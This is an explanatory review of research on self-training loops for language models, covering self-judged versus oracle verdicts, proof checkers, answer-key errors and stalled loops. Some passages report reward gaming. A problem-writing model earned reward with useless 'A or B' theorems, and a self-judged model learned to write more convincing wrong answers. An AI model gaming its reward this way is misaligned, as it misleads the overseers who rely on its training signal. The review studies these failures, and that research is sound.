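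Selection also pulls the model towards the checker's judgments. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, where the model estimates a set of numbers and the checker accepts data that roughly agree with its own estimate. Filtering improves the model at first by removing noise, but in the long run the model's estimate converges to the checker's. If the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 9 and the model starts at 13, the model can improve until it reaches 10 and then get worse as it moves to 9. A stricter checker changes how fast the model converges, but the model still ends up at the checker's estimate.

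Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became sharper with an outside checker and degraded badly without one. The checker added information the generator lacked, so the improvement is not evidence that a closed loop can improve.

Even good selection can reduce the variety of a model's solutions. In Rad and colleagues' theory, when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. A model can therefore reach full accuracy on its training problems while losing methods it might need for harder ones.

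Training models on earlier models' output does less damage than the word "collapse" suggests, at least over a modest number of rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The traits mostly persisted or faded, and with free-form documents as training data, only 12 of 270 trials showed a substantial increase. In the chat experiments, increases usually disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with different random seeds, and one disappeared when they used 26 initial examples instead of 24. When traits did grow, the text often became repetitive, in one case little more than emojis.

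The exception was continual preference training, in which each round continued from the latest model and rewarded its answers over the original model's. This often kept traits growing while the text stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly vanished when every round restarted from the original model. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and measured traits, not accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about reasoning. But they suggest that repeated copying is less dangerous than a reward that pushes the model in the same direction every round.

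### Can a closed loop create information?

A broader argument holds that a closed loop can't improve a model because it can't create information. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If M is some unknown fact about the world, D is everything the model has to work with, and Y is anything it calculates from D with the help of random numbers, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D),

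where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing the data can't make it reveal more about M than it already did. For a closed loop, D consists of the model's weights and the questions it receives.

The theorem is correct, but it only limits the amount of information and doesn't account for the work needed to use it. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, 83 and 97, so calculating them creates no information in this sense, but it still helps someone who needs them. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a single 1 hidden in a row of zeros. If the row has eight positions, it contains three bits of information about where the 1 is. Checking positions makes more of that information available to a reader without changing the row. A reader who has checked four positions has two bits on average, and one who has checked all eight has three.

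*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) turns this idea into a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Standard information theory assumes the observer has unlimited computing power. By the paper's measure, computation can create information, and the amount of information also depends on the order of the data.

How much the argument restricts a loop therefore depends on the task. If the weights and the questions contain no trace of when a treaty was signed, self-training cannot supply the date. A proof or a factorisation follows from things the model may already know, so a loop could in principle find it and train the model to produce it reliably. In practice, as in the odds model, the loop can still fail because the samples never include a right answer or because the judge ranks a wrong one higher.

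## How much is lost when a model's verdicts replace correct ones?

In the most direct test so far, Qi and colleagues at Google ran the same training loop in June 2026 with a model's own verdicts and with correct ones (oracle labels). A small model improved about 60 percent as much with its own verdicts as with correct ones. One larger model lost less by relying on its own verdicts, and two other models lost nearly all of the possible gain.

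### The puzzles and the loop

The main tests used Knights and Knaves, puzzles about an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. An answer counts as right only if it identifies everyone correctly.

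In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the dataset with a program that writes new puzzles and solves them, so the answer key is exact. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of types, from four with two people to 256 with eight. Checking an answer only requires comparing each statement with the type the answer assigns to its speaker, so the task should suit a model that judges its own answers.

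In the closed loop, the model gets puzzles with two or three people, without the solutions. It writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each answer 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepts an answer if at least ten verdicts are "correct", rejects it if at least ten are "incorrect", and otherwise discards it. DPO then trains the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. In the oracle version, a program compares each answer with the solution instead. The test puzzles have two to eight people, so most are harder than the training puzzles.

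The two versions can differ in the amount of training data as well as its accuracy, because the oracle never discards an answer as ambiguous.

### What the 4B model gained

The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
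| One round with critique and revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Self-judged on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One oracle round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Oracle on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

The two oracle results differ because 46.6 percent comes from one round on small puzzles, while 53.3 percent includes a second round on puzzles with four or five people. One round added 9.7 points with the self-judge and 15.6 with the oracle. Two rounds on the same sequence of puzzles added 13.8 and 22.3. In both cases, the gain with the self-judge was 62 percent of the gain with the oracle. Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points, but the 13-point figure compares one self-judged round with two oracle rounds.

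Moving to harder puzzles helped the self-judged model less than it appears to in the table. A second self-judged round on the small puzzles alone reached 43.3 percent, so the harder ones added only 1.5 points, which is within the variation between test runs.

The third self-judged round on small puzzles added almost nothing. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for that round, and only one improved on 43.3 percent, giving the 44.1 in the table. The others gave 40.4 to 42.6. A developer without an answer key would not have known which threshold to choose.

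Correct verdicts still helped a great deal at that stage. After one self-judged round, a round with oracle verdicts raised accuracy from 40.7 to 53.2 percent, while a second self-judged round raised it only to 43.3. After two self-judged rounds, an oracle round raised accuracy from 43.3 to 52.6 percent. The model's samples therefore still contained plenty to learn from, and its own verdicts limited its improvement.

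The order of the rounds also mattered. On the larger puzzles, a self-judged round followed by an oracle round reached 53.3 percent accuracy, the same as two oracle rounds. The reverse order reached 48.0 percent at best, and two of the four thresholds lowered accuracy. These results favour starting with self-training, at least for this model and task, although Qi and colleagues suggest that developers with few labels might start with supervised training and finish with self-training.

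### A judge that was barely better than chance

Gemma 3 4B made these gains despite being a poor judge. Qi and colleagues gave it 50 right and 50 wrong answers to training puzzles. It accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so 55 percent of its judgments were correct. After one self-judged round, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, although the loop had not trained it to judge.

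In the odds model, an acceptance ratio of 26 to 21 would raise accuracy from 62 to 67 percent on puzzles like those in training. The measured accuracy was 70.9 percent. The agreement is only rough, because DPO does more than filter answers and the ratio comes from a small sample.

The judge rejected nearly half of the correct answers, which may have done the most damage. A correct answer that the judge rejects can't be used as the better answer in a training pair, and it can be used as the worse one.

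In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verdicts, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an experiment in which judges needed to be much more accurate. Judges with 81 percent accuracy or less pushed a model below its starting level, and those with 92 percent or more improved it. Gemma's success at 55 percent suggests that no single accuracy level marks where self-judging begins to help. Whether it helps also depends on which errors the judge makes and how training uses its verdicts.

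### Bigger models and the cost of critique

In the version with critique, the judge explains what is wrong with an answer, and the model revises it up to four times. A training pair consists of an answer the judge rejected and the next revision, which it accepted. The table compares results in percent for one round of each method, using the best threshold for the self-judge.

| Model | Start | Self-judge | Critique and revision | Oracle |
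|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

The 12B model almost matched the oracle when it trained on its own critiques. Qi and colleagues report that it reached 98.5 percent of oracle performance, but that figure counts the 47.5 percent the model already scored before training. Its gain from training was 87 percent of the gain with the oracle, the best closed-loop result in the study. This comparison covers only one oracle round. A second round gained the 4B model another 6.7 points, but the paper reports no second oracle round for the 12B model, so the full loss from relying on its own verdicts is unknown.

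The 1B model's accuracy barely changed. Three of its four thresholds lowered accuracy, and its revisions spoiled right answers nearly as often as they fixed wrong ones. Among the Gemma models, the larger ones lost less when their own verdicts replaced the oracle's. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but got only 16 percent of the oracle's gain, so size alone doesn't predict how well a model's verdicts can replace the oracle's.

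Revision was also unreliable for the 4B model. In a sample of 100 answers, one round of revision fixed 27 of the 41 wrong answers but made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong. If the judge rejects a right answer and then accepts the wrong revision, training teaches the model to prefer the error.

These methods need far more computation than checking against an answer key. In an oracle round, the model writes eight answers per puzzle, and each is simply compared with the key. In a self-judged round, the model also writes 16 verdicts on each answer, or 128 per puzzle. If it revises each answer up to four times and judges every version 16 times, one puzzle can take 40 answers and 640 verdicts. Qi and colleagues found that extra verdicts were usually a better use of computation than extra answers.

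### Smaller gains on general reasoning

The gains were much smaller when Qi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a broad collection of reasoning questions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after one self-judged round. TabMWP contains maths problems with tables.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
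| Hardest MATH problems | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| TabMWP | +2.9 | +0.4 |
| Knights and Knaves | +2.2 | −0.5 |

Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs slightly lowered Gemma's scores on TabMWP and the puzzles. The experiment had no oracle version, because many of the questions ask for proofs or explanations that a program can't grade. It therefore shows how much the models gained, but not how much they lost by using their own verdicts instead of correct ones.

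Qi and colleagues plausibly suspect that the judge struggled with open-ended answers. However, Gemma 3 4B judged maths answers more accurately than puzzle answers (81 to 89 percent against 53 to 60 percent, depending on the prompt). Part of that difference arises because the model solves about 76 percent of MATH-500, so a judge that accepted every answer would be about that accurate. The model also had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it started at 89.2 percent.

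### When random scores beat the self-judge

In a second comparison from June 2026, *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 2,302 GSM8K questions that it had answered correctly in all eight samples. An answer key can't be used to rank these samples, so the scores ranked them by quality instead. The scores came from the model itself or a stronger model (Qwen3-30B), rewarded low entropy, or were random, as a control.

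Hiss and colleagues used each ranking to train the model in two ways. DPO used only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers, while the second method trained the model to imitate the highest-ranked answer and to learn the order of all eight. Before this training, the model scored 67.8 percent on the GSM8K test set.

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.7 | 64.6 |
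| Self-judge | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Low entropy | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.5 | 70.3 |

When trained on the full ranking, the model lost 3.2 points with random scores and 12.4 with its own verdicts, so the self-judge was worse than uninformative. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with those of the stronger judge, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so it tended to prefer answers that the stronger judge ranked lower. Low entropy had a correlation of 0.56 with the stronger judge's rankings. The same verdicts did less damage under DPO, probably because DPO used only two of the eight answers and kept the model closer to its starting point.

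The self-judge did better on long sums such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383. The model's accuracy on a harder test set was 10.6 percent before training. Training on sums that it always got right raised this to 19.4 percent when it imitated its own answers, 21.2 percent with the self-judge's full ranking and 29.3 percent with low entropy. On sums that the model usually got wrong, the self-judge also helped when combined with an answer key. After the key separated right answers from wrong ones, DPO reached 34.9 percent with pairs chosen by the self-judge, compared with 29.6 percent with pairs chosen at random.

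Low-entropy training lost its advantage in the instruction-tuned version of the model. It lowered the model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 82.1 percent, while the stronger judge raised it by only 0.1 points. Post-training usually lowers a model's entropy, so lowering it further may bring little improvement. Hiss and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point using questions with known answers, so even the self-judged results relied on some outside checking.

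More judges are not necessarily a substitute for correct answers. Zhou's self-judged model learned to write more convincing wrong answers, and rewarding only answers that judges from three model families all accepted did not solve the problem. Training on majority votes comes closer to training on true labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that the two methods push the model in nearly the same direction at each step, though training on true labels still gives better final results.

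### What small models leave open

These experiments can't establish how much a frontier model would lose by grading itself. They used models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and three sizes of Gemma are too few to project a trend to much larger systems. The puzzles would also be a poor test for a frontier model. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 solved 86 percent of the eight-person puzzles in 2024, which leaves little room for a difference between two sources of verdicts to show. The wider literature has similar gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, few models had more than 32 billion weights, and most tasks were mathematical.

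The closest evidence from a frontier model comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. Their method labels a set of examples together by searching for labels that the model can predict from one another and that obey a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The rule prevents the model from giving everything the same label.

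For judging maths solutions, fine-tuning Llama 3 models on their own labels worked as well as fine-tuning them on correct ones. For judging factual claims, a 70-billion-parameter model did about as well with its own labels, but an 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse. The method failed when the correct labels depended on an arbitrary preference. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the model's labels were no better than chance, because nothing in its training connected the sun with good poetry.

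They then used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a frontier model in mid-2025. They trained one assistant using a reward model trained on those labels, and a second using a reward model trained on human labels. Another Anthropic reward model graded both. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The comparison was with human preferences rather than correct verdicts, so it does not measure what an answer key or program tests would have added in maths and coding.

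## Which outside checkers keep a loop improving?

Qi and colleagues' small model improved more with correct verdicts than with its own, but they tested correct verdicts for at most two rounds. Longer experiments show that loops with an outside checker also stall. A checker keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but the model also needs problems that it solves sometimes but not always. Loops have kept improving longest when researchers combined a sound checker with a supply of such problems. Most methods for restarting a stalled loop work by making unsolved problems solvable for the model.

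### Keeping what the answer key accepts

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a method that many later loops follow. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, a few worked examples and had it write solutions to the questions in a training set. They kept the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the new model to write the next batch.

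GPT-J initially got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 percent of one- to five-digit sums right. On GSM8K's word problems, 36 rounds raised accuracy only from 3.1 to 10.1 percent. The model's solutions matched the answer key on just a quarter of the training problems, and the other problems added nothing to the training data.

For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked for a solution that led to it. They then stored the solution without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. With hints, the model learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it usually mastered each length only after the next shorter one. On CommonSenseQA, hints raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, ten more rounds with hints added only 0.6 percentage points.

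In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe to Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each MATH problem and kept at most ten correct ones. The largest model scored 41 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3 percent, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than extra sampling.

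On APPS, a set of programming problems with tests, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on new problems, even as accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 APPS problems to train on, compared with 7,500 from MATH.

As in the oranges problem, an answer key can also accept a right answer that came from bad reasoning, and this happens more often when the answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60. If each question has five options, about 12 of the guesses will be right, so guesses make up 12 of the 52 accepted solutions, or 23 percent. With yes-or-no questions, about 30 of the guesses will be right, and they make up 43 percent of accepted solutions.

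Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they sampled more randomly to find more right answers. The resulting models performed worse, and in arithmetic their written working became nonsensical. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints because, in early tests, hints produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) argues that the damage from such solutions builds up over several rounds, and proposes checking the reasoning before training on it.

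### What a proof checker allows

A proof checker such as Lean examines every step, so a wrong proof can't pass by luck. This matters most on problems that a model rarely solves. Suppose 1 percent of its attempts are right. If the checker never accepts a wrong attempt, a developer can sample until one passes, with a 99 percent chance of success within 500 attempts. If the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong attempts, about half of the accepted ones will be wrong. On a harder problem, where 0.1 percent of attempts are right, over 90 percent of those accepted by the same checker will be wrong.

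*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained with feedback from the proof checker Lean. A language model first translated about 1 million maths problems into 80 million formal statements. A network with 3 billion weights then proposed proof steps, a search procedure tried combinations of them, and Lean checked each step. Each step subtracted one point from the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. The network trained on the successful attempts and then tried the remaining statements again. Mistranslated statements were still useful for training because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean could check either result.

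AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a hard problem. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs the same loop on them. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues gave their method the same name, but AlphaProof's reward comes from Lean instead of a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

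| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Success kept rising with more computation, though the last row uses 360,000 times as much as the first.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A second system solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal, the first medal-level result by an AI system. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them. The guesses were useful even though nearly all were wrong, because Lean checked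 proofs reliably.

### When the model also writes the problems

AlphaProof's training problems came from people. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had a model write additional ones and kept the loop going for 200 rounds. They started with 3,323 formal theorems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that had already trained extensively with Lean. In each round, the model tried to prove every theorem eight times. For each theorem still unsolved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one, and the first copy tried to prove that too. The problem-writing copy earned

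reward = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30 percent of its batch. R_guide is the grade a third copy, the Guide, gave the problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning solved about 60 percent of the theorems and left 1,346 unsolved. The self-play loop solved almost a tenth of those and was still finding proofs late in the run. After 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, the small model had proved more theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight version could prove in four attempts each. Because the number of attempts was so unequal, the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer. The small model's success rate within eight attempts also rose steadily, so it had not just accumulated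 lucky proofs.

Without the Guide, the problem-writer learned to earn rewards with useless problems. Over 80 percent of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10 percent of the original theorems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The model proved more of these invented theorems but fewer of the originals. Lean checked the proofs correctly throughout, but it doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving.

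The Guide, a self-judge inside a loop with an outside checker, added only a little. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the loop would eventually solve 67.1 percent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. Those estimates shifted by up to about 1.1 points when the researchers refitted them to part of the data. The Guide's judgment also relied on human input, since the researchers wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems for flaws.

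*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems and used a Python interpreter as the checker. Each task has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the model writes a program that reverses a list and drops the first item, and chooses the input [1, 2, 3]. Python runs the program and gets [2, 1]. The model can then practise three skills, with Python checking each answer: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that turns the input into the output.

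The model earns 1 point for a correct answer. For writing a task, it earns 1 minus its average success rate on that task, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. This formula gives the highest rewards for tasks that are barely solvable, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. The model earns 0.875 for writing a task that it solves once in eight attempts, but only 0.5 for one that it solves half the time.

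Average scores on maths and programming tests rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-weight model's maths scores rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Some of the improvement probably came from tidier answers, as in other experiments that started from base models.

Running a program checks answers to Absolute Zero's tasks more reliably than ordinary tests check whether a program is correct. When the task is to predict a program's output, the interpreter supplies the full answer. Tests for a program that must work on every input cover only some of those inputs, so wrong programs can pass, as they did in Shinn and colleagues' experiments.

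Absolute Zero's accuracy declined even with reliable verdicts. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several self-training methods on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell for all of them, including STaR and Absolute Zero. With R-Zero, which uses majority votes, accuracy on 500 separate maths problems peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 percent by round 15.

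R-Zero also scored higher than Absolute Zero in their main comparison, averaging 48.9 percent against 46.5 percent on seven maths tests. R-Zero's model practised on maths questions, while Absolute Zero's practised on code. A weaker checker can therefore give better results if the practice problems are closer to the test.

### Graders that learn from correct answers

Most mathematical writing isn't in a formal language, so Lean can't check it, and an answer key doesn't cover the steps. One solution is to train a model to grade the steps, using correct solutions or human grades as the reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a loop that alternates between training a grader of written proofs and using it to train a proof-writing model. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the flaws the grader reports are real. The proof-writing model receives a higher reward if it finds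 and fixes flaws before it finishes. As the proofs get harder to grade, the system runs the grader more times on each and uses the combined verdicts as new training labels, without human annotation.

This resembles a closed loop, but it starts with a meta-verifier that learned from human feedback, as Wu and Raghunathan (2026) note in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. The automatic labels are also limited because combining one grader's verdicts won't reveal a flaw that the grader misses every time.

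Wu and Raghunathan use reference solutions to train their grader instead. They observe that a model that can't find the flaw in an attempt often can when it is also given a correct solution, because it only has to compare the two. They give one copy of Qwen3-8B the problem, an attempt and the reference solution. They then train a second copy, which gets only the problem and the attempt, to produce feedback similar to the first copy's. They also reward correct verdicts separately, using the known answers. After training, the grader works without reference solutions.

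They tested it in a loop where Qwen3-8B revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. On maths problems that the model had solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy was 20.6 percent with an untrained grader and 27.4 percent with the trained one. The untrained grader's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. On science questions that the model had never answered correctly in the initial tests, accuracy rose from 1.5 to 21.0 percent with the trained grader, but only to 2.1 percent with an untrained one.

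The explanation of the error mattered as well as the verdict. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts, feedback from the untrained grader added 5.2 points over simply stating that the answer was wrong, and feedback from the trained grader added another 3.2. Training on verdicts alone helped only marginally. A smaller grader, with 4 billion weights, did nearly as well as the 8-billion version, reaching 26.4 percent.

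### Restarting a stalled loop

STaR's hints were an early attempt to restart a loop with outside information. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) explains why hints often fail. A model that has seen the solution writes steps it would never have thought of alone, and sometimes mentions the hint. Training on this text teaches the model to refer to information it won't have at test time.

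One method starts from a failed attempt by Qwen3-8B. The model compares the attempt with the reference solution and writes a diagnosis that leaves out the answer. The method then finds a point in the attempt where the diagnosis would most change the next token, and the model rewrites everything after it. At each step, the model can choose only tokens that it would have given a probability above 2 percent without the diagnosis. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent with the diagnosis, but would give the first only 1 percent without it. The method removes the first token and rescales the others to 75 and 25 percent. If the new attempt fails, the process repeats, up to four times.

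They applied this to 197 problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. The method found correct solutions to 147 of them. The model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. Fine-tuning on the new solutions and then resuming reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on three recent competitions to 66.8 percent, compared with 61.9 percent for continued reinforcement learning alone.

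With more direct hints, the model solved more problems but learned less from the solutions. In a single round, it solved 92.9 percent of the problems when guided by the diagnosis without the 2 percent rule, compared with 32.0 percent with the rule. But when Wu, Kong and colleagues trained the model on solutions it had written while seeing the full reference solution, average accuracy was 62.0 percent, almost the same as without those solutions. For every method, they report the checkpoint that did best on these same three competitions, so all of these figures are probably a little high.

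Wu and Raghunathan got a stalled model improving again in another way, by training it inside the revision loop. The model answers, receives feedback from a fixed grader and revises, and it is rewarded if the final version matches the answer key. The table gives accuracy in percent for four versions of Qwen3-8B. The first had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other three continued training from it.

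| Further training | First answer | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Revising with its own untrained feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Revising with the trained grader's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The first answer improved even though the reward depended on the last one. More of the same reinforcement learning brought no gain. The model in the third row never used a reference solution but still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in first answers, so most of the renewed improvement came from practising revision with an answer key. This is probably because a problem with no correct first answers can still produce some correct revisions, which gives the model something to learn from. Reference solutions helped more with revised answers, but the model without them still got 70 percent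 of that gain.

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related approach that starts a phase of training on self-verification whenever the model's answers stop improving. According to the report, this made training converge faster and improved the answers.

New data can also restart a loop if a developer can tell when the old data has run out. To detect this, Wang, Li and colleagues train a small language model on the text from one round and test how well it predicts the text from the next. Their measure is

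C = (average prediction error on the new round) − (average prediction error on the previous round).

If the errors are 1.5 and 1.2, C is 0.3, which means the new round contains patterns that the previous one did not. The loop stops when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. In tests, C fell below this level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 53.6 to 55.7 percent when the researchers then added outside examples that resembled its failures.

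C can be low even when a round contains something new. In theory, C equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in their entropy. If the new text is different but also less varied, the two terms can cancel. C works as a warning of failure in these experiments partly because a failing loop tends to produce less varied text.

### Where checkers run out

Answer keys contain errors. One CommonSenseQA question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. Both "airport" and "train station" are options, but the key accepts only "train station". A loop that trains on this question will teach the model to give the key's answer, and a model that reasons better is less likely to choose that answer at first.

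A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 machine-translated theorems and discarded about a third, which the model GPT-5 mini had flagged as impossible to prove because of translation errors. AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated statements, but experts translated the problems by hand for the 2024 Olympiad, where a correct proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points.

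The compute required limits who can run these loops. AlphaProof's main training took 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and each of the three Olympiad problems it solved took another two to three days of training on variants of that problem. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that most academic groups couldn't afford this much compute.

Delay is a bigger obstacle when the checker is a physical experiment. Bailey and colleagues' loop needed 6.3 million attempts to overtake the larger model. If checking each attempt took a one-hour experiment, a laboratory running a thousand at once would need nearly nine months. Experiments can also give noisy results, so the loop may need to repeat them. Simulators are faster, but the model may learn to exploit their errors. Bailey and colleagues point out that a model inventing its own tasks for a robot would have to specify the goal, the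 environment and the test of success, whereas a formal theorem comes with its test.

Some goals have no checker. Hubert and colleagues distinguish between solving problems with known concepts and building new theories, which requires a sense of which ideas are interesting. Lean can't check whether an idea is interesting. Chen and colleagues make the same point about research more generally, arguing that ranking checkers by reliability helps with testing an idea but not with choosing which ideas are worth testing. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful about imperfect checkers, noting that people often learn from problems they set themselves, with only their own fallible judgment of whether they have succeeded.

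## Does self-training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

Even a perfect checker can only reward answers that the model has already produced. Training on those answers might make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, or it might let the model solve problems it couldn't solve at all. Experiments have mostly found gains in reliability. The evidence for new ability comes mainly from long training runs and from tasks that combine skills the model already has. Much of this research used reinforcement learning with an answer key or program tests. A closed loop has no such outside check to learn from, so there is little reason to expect it to add more ability than these methods do.

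### One attempt and many

The usual test compares a model before and after training, first with one attempt at each problem and then with many. Suppose there are two problems, A and B. The base model, meaning the model before training, solves A in 5 percent of attempts and B in 50 percent. After training, it never solves A and solves B in 90 percent. The table gives the average pass@k in percent.

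| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 98.1 | 50.0 |

The trained model scores higher than the original with one or two attempts and lower with three or more, a reversal known as a pass@k crossover. Training seems to have made the model more capable if it is tested with only one attempt, but results with 64 attempts clearly show that it became reliable on B and lost the ability to solve A.

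In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in maths, programming and image-based problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with an answer key and tested it on those problems and on 821 similar new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
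|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, single-attempt accuracy more than quadrupled, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. On new problems, the last 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by 4.4 points. In a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

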